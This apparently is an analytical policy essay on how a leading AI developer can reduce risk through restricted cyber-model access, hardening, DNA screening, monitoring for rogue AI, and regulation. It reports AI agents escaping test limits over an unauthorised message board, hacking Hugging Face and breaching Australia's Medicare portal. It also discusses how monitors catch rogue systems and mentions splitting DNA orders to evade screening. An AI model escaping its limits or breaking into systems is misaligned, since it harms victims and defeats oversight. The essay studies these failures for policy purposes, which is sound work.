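OpenAI chose a different balance between wide access and the risk of misuse. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders less restricted versions through its Trusted Access programme. By May it was helping American federal, state and local agencies and foreign allies to sign up. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI offered the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber only to security professionals, as a limited preview. The Hacker News compares OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives defenders access to that model, with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use Claude without certain safeguards.

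Vetting individual users reaches more defenders than choosing 50 organisations, but each extra user is another chance for an attacker to get through. Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it merged Glasswing and the verification programme into three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, which partly inspired Anthropic's OSS Scanner, automatically tests open-source projects and reports the faults to their maintainers. The maintainers don't need to be vetted, because they receive the results rather than access to a powerful hacking model, but they still have to write the patches.

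Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two weeks of testing by vetted partners with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but maintainers take about that long to patch a single serious flaw.

### Whether the model was special

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy" about so many discoveries and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

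He may be largely right about finding flaws. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations in May were 262 per cent above their 2025 level. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the increase could reflect more searching as much as a more capable model. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

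Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits, an ability that also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves time at the checking stage, where Glasswing is slowest. But if older models could have found many of the same flaws, companies could have started the search earlier and with less secrecy. Defenders needed money and people at least as much as the strongest model.

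Anthropic says it withholds details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would endanger everyone who uses the software. That danger justifies withholding the details for a while, but without them outsiders cannot check most of the claims. By November, Anthropic's public ledger covered only 19 per cent of the suspected flaws.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has examined the public evidence. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used only two of them. Garrity thinks this suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That is hard to judge, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the defence had succeeded. His stronger evidence is the rise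 in duplicates on the ledger from two in September to 1,670 in November. He argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the flaw first. Users are still safer when that happens, but less of the improvement is due to Anthropic's model.

### Who chooses, and who profits

Restricted access lets a private company decide whose software gets help first. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic both chose and applied it. The company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Governments can also influence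 the choice. Axios cites a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access to Mythos, on national security grounds.

The main reply is that repairs also help people without access to the model. When a maintainer fixes a widely used open-source library, everyone who updates it benefits, including Anthropic's competitors. Organisations without access still have to wait for those repairs, and they get no help from the model with code that only they use. Meanwhile, Anthropic holds a list of thousands of unpatched flaws, which would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it.

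Supporters of open models prefer to give everyone the same tools. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power. An article in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should focus on strengthening defences. The release of GLM-5.3 supports that forecast, but a temporary restriction was still useful because a few months of exclusive access allowed Mozilla and others to make repairs. An immediate open release would have given attackers the same model at the same time.

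Anthropic also gained commercially. Glasswing brought it publicity and close relations with large potential customers, and it sells a security product to companies worried about the flaws its models find. Seven months after the launch, it reached a valuation of about $2 trillion in its stock-market debut (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Its warnings about GLM-5.3 also support the case for closed models like its own. But Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding Mythos Preview and gave away a great deal of computing, and nobody outside the company can say whether it gained more than it lost.

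Profit doesn't make the repairs less useful, and it makes defensive deployment easier for a company to sustain than a pause. The share of the danger from others that deployment removes, r, depends on how many flaws people repair before attackers can use them. But a company that profits from deployment may judge r by the thousands of flaws its model has found.

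## Hardening society beyond software

Project Glasswing dealt with software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Powerful AI may also help people attack in ways that no patch can prevent, for example with an engineered virus. Hardening means making society's systems more difficult to damage, whoever attacks them. A developer can support much of this work without trusting its model, because money and warnings are useful even if the model isn't deployed. In the earlier example with an inaction risk of 20 per cent, hardening that prevented a quarter of the catastrophes would reduce the risk to 15 per cent without any deployment, compared with 18.5 per cent under the best choice in that example.

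### The window before a capability spreads

The developer that spends most on AI will usually encounter a dangerous capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training. Cheaper chips turn each dollar into more computation, and better algorithms turn the same computation into more performance. Together they give

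p = f(i),

where p is the AI model's performance and f improves over time.

As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The leader can also build a better model with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. So the leader keeps discovering new capabilities while its older ones spread to other developers.

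Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation image-recognition algorithms needed halved every nine months. If both trends applied to this model, the cost of training an equivalent would halve about every six and a half months. A developer with $100 million could train an equivalent after about 22 months, and a developer with $10 million could do so after about 43.

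Society can use this time to adapt. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). A leader that keeps its discovery secret wastes part of this buffer, because nobody else knows what to prepare for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading.

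In practice, the window can be much shorter than 22 months. The calculation assumes that everyone trains their own model, but people can also use weights that were published or stolen. In hacking, defenders had just under five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A cautious leader may also shorten the window by putting safety ahead of capability, which reduces its lead.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways society can adapt: making harmful uses of AI less likely, stopping them from succeeding, and limiting the damage if they do succeed. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, this could mean better detection of intruders, AI-assisted defence, and spare equipment with plans for quick repairs. A developer can help with all of these, but infrastructure operators have to make the physical changes, such as installing spare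 transformers in power stations.

### When ten times the resources are enough

The value of the window depends on the offence–defence balance, or how hard it is to counter a given attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that even cybersecurity has no single balance, because the term can refer to the difficulty of an attack, the damage it does or its effect on stability. The balance also depends on how many times an attacker has to succeed.

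In a series of independent contests where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources, a defender with ten times the attacker's resources wins ten out of 11 on average.

| What the attacker must do | Equal resources | Defender has 10 times as much | Defender has 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a single contest | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Win three contests in a row | 13% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
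| Win at least one of 20 contests | Almost 100% | 85% | 18% |

A tenfold advantage is ample if the attacker must break through three separate layers of security, but not if the attacker can try 20 times and needs to succeed only once. The table's figures also depend on the defender having the full advantage in every contest. If the defender has to guard 20 targets at once while the attacker concentrates on one, the attacker has twice the defender's resources at that target and a 67 per cent chance of winning.

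These odds improve for the defender if failure is costly. An attacker who risks arrest with each attempt may never make 20 of them.

Resources also help less when people have to build and install the defence. Suppose designing a vaccine takes 30 days, and testing, manufacturing and distributing it takes another 200. Ten times the computing power might reduce the design time to three days, but the process would still take 203 days. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every ten days would exceed 100 million cases by then if nothing else slowed it. Starting work on the vaccine 30 days earlier would divide that number by eight, so early detection could achieve more than a much better design model.

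Defenders also have to use the resources they have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Large technology firms pay for the best available security, and their customers get some of the benefit. But many organisations also run software they wrote themselves, which they have to protect at their own expense.

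### Biological defence

Biological attacks are hard to defend against because a single release could start an epidemic and many of the defences are physical. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities once limited to state programmes are becoming available to many more people, partly because of AI. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that AI has already helped scientists produce new viruses, and calls for several layers of defence.

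DNA suppliers can provide one layer of defense by checking what customers order. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes this largely voluntary practice a condition of federal research funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

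The policy does not cover laboratories without federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from two biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could avoid screening by splitting an order into short pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter DNA without ordering it, and that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use.

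It is also slow compared with AI progress. The White House issued the policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. A five-month window would close long before then, so governments need to start building such defences before a developer finds the capability.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could still order from one of them, Monrad and colleagues also want policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Screening can deter attackers as well as block orders, because verified screeners will report flagged orders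 to authorities such as the FBI.

National rules may also affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers, without waiting for a treaty.

A leading developer could use its model to look for dangerous sequences that screening software misses, and give the results to the agencies and companies that maintain the software. It could also help design vaccines and tests for new pathogens. But Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Any cure would still need clinical trials, factories and people to administer it. Gronvall, who considers screening only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccine development, hospital readiness and other preparations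 for natural or man-made pandemics.

Money may therefore be a developer's most useful contribution. Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to making society more resilient to AI. That could buy a great deal of equipment, but it cannot replace public authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes US biosecurity governance as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

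### Finding rogue AI systems

Karnofsky suggested that a developer could use trusted AI to look for misaligned systems operating in the world. The developer would search public data and its own products' records for signs of their activity, expose what it found and help others obstruct these systems. A rogue system might, for example, open accounts under false names, rent computers with stolen money or recruit people to act for it.

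Such activity would be rare, which makes it hard to find. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and ten of these involve a rogue system. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of rogue tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. Investigators would have to check more than 1,100 alarms for each real case. AI could do much of the checking, but then its reliability would matter more. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed one of the four break-ins by its own models, although the company knew what it was looking for.

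A developer also has no record of systems that run on other people's computers, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately. Companies that rent out computing power could see more. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies verify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. They also warn about privacy, since protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring private messages.

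### Competing with misaligned systems

Safe AI might also make it harder for misaligned AI to gain resources. A rogue system seeking power needs money, computers, and people or other AI systems to help it. Karnofsky argued that if aligned systems were already working throughout the economy, misaligned ones would have to compete with them for these resources. If a safe model does an hour's programming for $2, a rogue system can't earn $50 for the same work. Careless developers would also find it harder to raise money for their next model.

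Cheaper programming from safe systems would limit what a rogue system could earn honestly, but it wouldn't stop the system from stealing or blackmailing people. A rogue system also doesn't need to outgrow the safe ones if a small share of the world's resources is enough for one devastating attack. A careless developer avoids the safety tax, so it may be able to undercut the safe product. The competition argument is strongest against a system that has to grow slowly and openly before it becomes dangerous.

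Spreading AI through the economy also makes a mistake about alignment more harmful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. If the developer had wrongly judged its system safe, it would have given a misaligned AI access to the power grid and the banks. A cautious developer that is still unsure whether its system is aligned has good reason to start with uses that people can easily reverse.

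### Whether resilience can be the main defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as only one of many defences against AI risks. They call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". Resilience includes hardening and the ability to recover and adapt after damage. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning one company's model cannot protect society from the others. They also think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in capabilities does, which would give institutions time to adapt.

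They also argue against the main alternative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and the essay argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

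Critics reply that this underestimates what AI could become. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI would change the world too much for comparisons with ordinary technologies to hold. Some critics go further and hold that no hardening would withstand a misaligned system far more capable than its opponents, because people can close only the routes of attack they can imagine. They compare the defenders to a weak chess player, who loses to a grandmaster even with ten times as long to think. Such a system might not need to attack if people already relied on it for their decisions.

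Slow institutions also delay defenders. A hospital may take years to adopt new equipment, while an attacker needs nobody's approval. But the critics' argument applies only when the gap in capability is large. While a cautious developer leads, its own system is the one most likely to be far beyond everyone's defences. Hardening is therefore better suited to reducing inaction risk than action risk. It cannot make up for weak evidence that the leader's system is aligned. If a careless developer pulls far ahead, governments may have to suppress its project instead of relying on defence.

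Evidence about the pace of progress could help settle the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If agents keep failing, that would favour resilience, because AI would be less likely to improve suddenly by automating its own development. Rapid success would strengthen the critics' case, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement has about doubled already gives them some support.

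Direct evidence about defences is scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's ability to cope with particular shocks from advanced AI. Resilience would look more promising if damage from attacks stayed level as models improved, or if screening software kept catching sequences designed by the newest models. In the UK AI Security Institute's December test, GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run, which makes resilience look less promising, although no defenders were present.

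A more informative experiment would have an older model defend a network against a newer one, using 10 and then 100 times the newer model's computing power. If the extra computing power made up for the gap between the models, defenders could hold out against a somewhat stronger system. If it helped little, the critics would have a much stronger case. A leading developer is well placed to run this experiment because it has the newest model before anyone else.

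## Supplying evidence and standards to regulators

The company with the most capable model usually sees a new danger first, often months before it releases the model. Governments cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of, and rivals may dismiss the danger as speculation. A cautious developer can reduce inaction risk by telling others what it has found and helping governments turn good safety practice into rules for every developer. It can do this even if it doesn't trust its model, since a model's misbehavior is some of the most useful evidence.

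METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and the pace of progress otherwise staying the same. Scores from Anthropic's internal models contradict this, and the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

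Besides test results, a developer can give regulators demonstrations of misbehaviour, reports of real incidents, safety methods that others can copy, and drafts of the rules it thinks governments should adopt. A demonstration can persuade people whom a score would not, because most legislators don't know how to interpret a 12-point rise on a benchmark but can understand a recording of a model lying to its supervisor.

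### Who should see what

Karnofsky recommended selective information sharing, which should make rivals more careful without speeding them up. The table applies this idea to information a leading developer is likely to have.

| Information | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods that work | Everyone | Rivals that adopt them become less dangerous |
| The overall level of risk and the main reasons for it | Everyone | Voters, customers and rivals can respond |
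| Accounts of a model's misbehaviour | Victims and regulators at once, then everyone | Victims need time to repair the damage |
| Test results that reveal how to do harm | Government agencies and vetted defenders | Criminals could use them too |
| Training methods, bottlenecks and forecasts of progress | Outside evaluators and regulators | They reveal the pace of progress but would help rivals |
| Model weights | Nobody outside the company | Whoever has the weights has the system |

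Many findings belong in more than one row. Suppose a developer discovers that AI has tripled the speed of its research. The public has good reason to want to know, but rivals would also learn from the evidence which uses of AI are worth copying. The developer can publish the conclusion and show the evidence only to someone who can vouch for it. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has suggested sharing such information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that competitors might still learn something useful, and that a company that must disclose the risks it finds may stop looking for them.

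The earlier risk calculation gives a sense of how much a leak matters. A developer that deployed after three months faced a total risk of 18.5 per cent. The inaction risk was 20 per cent, and the developer's system removed a fifth of it. If publishing a detailed finding helps rivals catch up, so that the system removes only 15 per cent of the inaction risk, the total rises to 19.5 per cent. But if the same finding also makes rivals careful enough to reduce the inaction risk from 20 to 18.8 per cent, the total falls back to about 18.5 per cent. A small gain in rivals' caution can therefore make up for a sizeable loss of lead. Neither effect is easy to measure, so a company that prefers secrecy can always justify it by assuming that publication would greatly reduce its lead.

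### From company policies to law

The first safety frameworks were voluntary, and companies could rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause. Lawmakers have since legally required companies to publish a framework and follow it.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The EU presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is one of these. Companies that sign the code send a safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish summaries only where this helps to reduce risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance another way.

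California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It covers risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's summary. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any outside involvement. The statute also provides a confidential channel for large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). This matters for the deployment problem because a company may use its most dangerous model for research without releasing it to the public.

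Developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The public will receive less information than the state, through anonymised annual summaries of incidents that the emergency office must begin publishing by January 2027 (Fisher Phillips).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

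| Rule | What the public sees | What the government receives | Time to report an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Some summaries | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Act's duties apply, and the Commission can enforce them |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
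| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under these rules, each company mostly decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework. If it violates its framework, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

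The reporting rules also have a large gap. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents evaded the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the incidents SB 53 covers include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside the law's definition of an incident, although regulators would most like to hear about a failure of control before it injures someone.

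OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi (2026, *Trust but Verify*) expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

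### Anthropic's proposal to governments

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on transparency laws and similar measures because nothing more had seemed possible. He no longer thought these were enough. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government.

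The framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report that also covers any internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. Under Anthropic's standard for these reports, a reader of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything the company knows.

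Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic is less definite about how a government should stop a dangerous model. It offers several options, from fines to a ban on deploying further models, and suggests ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One option would let the agency act only when a company has broken a listed rule or a risk assessment has found a significant danger of catastrophe, and not on the agency's own view of the risk. This would protect developers from a hostile government, but the agency could not act on a danger that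 both the company and its evaluator had missed.

The fear of a hostile government has some basis. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed an old political grudge. If governments act arbitrarily on reports of weak safeguards, companies will be slower to share such reports.

By November Amodei was asking for more, including a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, though only through a well-defined process. He also wants every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have. According to Lotz (2026), in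 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he thinks a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed.

### What outsiders learned in 2026

The record so far is mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. These cases are useful to researchers and regulators, and publishing them did not help the company's reputation. But most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later.

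In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The American laws might not have helped. Their deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, which can take a long time, as Anthropic found with its own test transcripts. The report would also have gone to an American state, not to Australia. The definition of a critical incident in Anthropic's framework does not clearly include a break-in by a model. It covers stolen weights and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A rule designed for the Medicare case would need a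 lower threshold for harm and a duty to warn the victim.

Anthropic's dealings with METR are the most developed example of selective sharing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, the argument relied on a survey about model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

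METR then got much closer to the evidence by working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

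Most of the key evidence is missing from the public version because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. But readers cannot check METR's judgement for themselves. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned examination of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The examination would have provided valuable evidence about whether the company is as cautious as it claims.

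Anthropic's August report shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is small, but the public wording was more reassuring than the private discussion. The public version fell short of the standard for public reports that Anthropic had proposed two months earlier.

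Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety.

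Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details that would help its rivals, but that reason applies much less to a confidential request from a legislature. A parliamentary committee may have neither the security nor the technical staff to handle such material well. The UK AI Security Institute, which already tests Anthropic's models before release, could read the full assessment and advise the committee. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful solution, a subpoena from the US Congress.

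### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Bass (2026), in a polemical social media post, extends the charge to METR. He claims that the charitable money behind METR and many other safety organisations depends on the value of Anthropic's shares, so METR cannot harm the company without putting its own funding at risk.

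METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it used free access to the company's models. This contradicts Bass's claim that the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll, but it does not rule out an indirect interest through donors. Bass's theory is very hard to test, because he treats alarming findings as publicity for Anthropic, and a reassuring finding would look like protection. Requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' shareholdings would be more useful than debating his theory. Anthropic's framework already suggests that evaluators disclose their funding and any shares they own.

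A developer can gain from rules based on its own practice, because it already does much of what they require while competitors have to change. According to PPC Land, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic proposed that developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, with room for redactions. The law contains all of these. Compliance also costs large companies less in proportion to their size. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 4 per cent for one with $500 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, so the burden would fall mainly on medium-sized competitors. Amodei has also called for export controls and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. These measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

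However, companies can also influence regulation by asking for rules that are too weak, not only too strict. In California, industry pressure weakened the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. Anthropic endorsed the resulting law and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised it for leaving developers flexibility.

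Staff who move between government and industry are another source of suspicion. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a senior role for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister. Clifford intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The parliamentary science committee called this a clear conflict of interest. The minister responsible wrote that officials had agreed safeguards in August, one of which barred Clifford from taking part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). Clifford resigned as chair four days after the announcement. The case shows why people distrust advice from a company that hires former government advisers, but it is not evidence that Anthropic captured a regulator, because ARIA does not regulate AI companies.

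The usual safeguards against capture are outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and a legal right of access. All three are weaker in practice than in Anthropic's proposals. METR works at the invitation of the companies it assesses, and has noted that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. California protects only employees whose work involves critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Anthropic's framework would protect all employees and contractors who report concerns in good faith.

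A right of access would help most, because an evaluator has less reason to soften its criticism if the company cannot exclude it. It would also have constrained Anthropic this year by preventing it from dropping the examination of its computing power, which is some evidence against the capture theory. But Anthropic can act on its proposals before they become law. It could make a convincing start by sending the UK AI Security Institute the unredacted assessment.

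### Whether warnings slow rivals or spur them

A warning about a powerful model also tells rivals that such a model is possible. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, every other developer learned that a model could be that good at hacking. Z.ai released a comparable model a few months later, but it was probably building that model anyway, so the release does not prove that the warning sped anyone up. A careful rival may take METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled as a reason to slow down, while an ambitious one sees proof that automating research works. The redactions hide the method from both, but the ambitious rival still has a stronger reason to look for it.

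Evidence of misbehaviour is less likely to have this effect, because no company wants agents that break into strangers' computers. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 suggests that such evidence can alter a company's position, at least when its own models misbehaved. A rival's warning is easier to dismiss as marketing, but it would be more persuasive if competitors could reproduce the failure in their own models. A cautious developer should therefore share its tests along with its results.

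Regulators are also a better audience than rivals in one respect, because they do not profit from building the system. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the British business committee asked the four developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour and of evidence that human control may be failing. Such a rule would apply even to developers that warnings had not persuaded. It would also give each company evidence about the others, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see one another's progress.

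## Agreements between developers to slow down

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If the leading companies slow down together, each can spend time on safety without falling behind the others. Several of their chief executives have said they like the idea, but the companies have not yet agreed on a limit.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to go slowly or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's, on an arbitrary scale.

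| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

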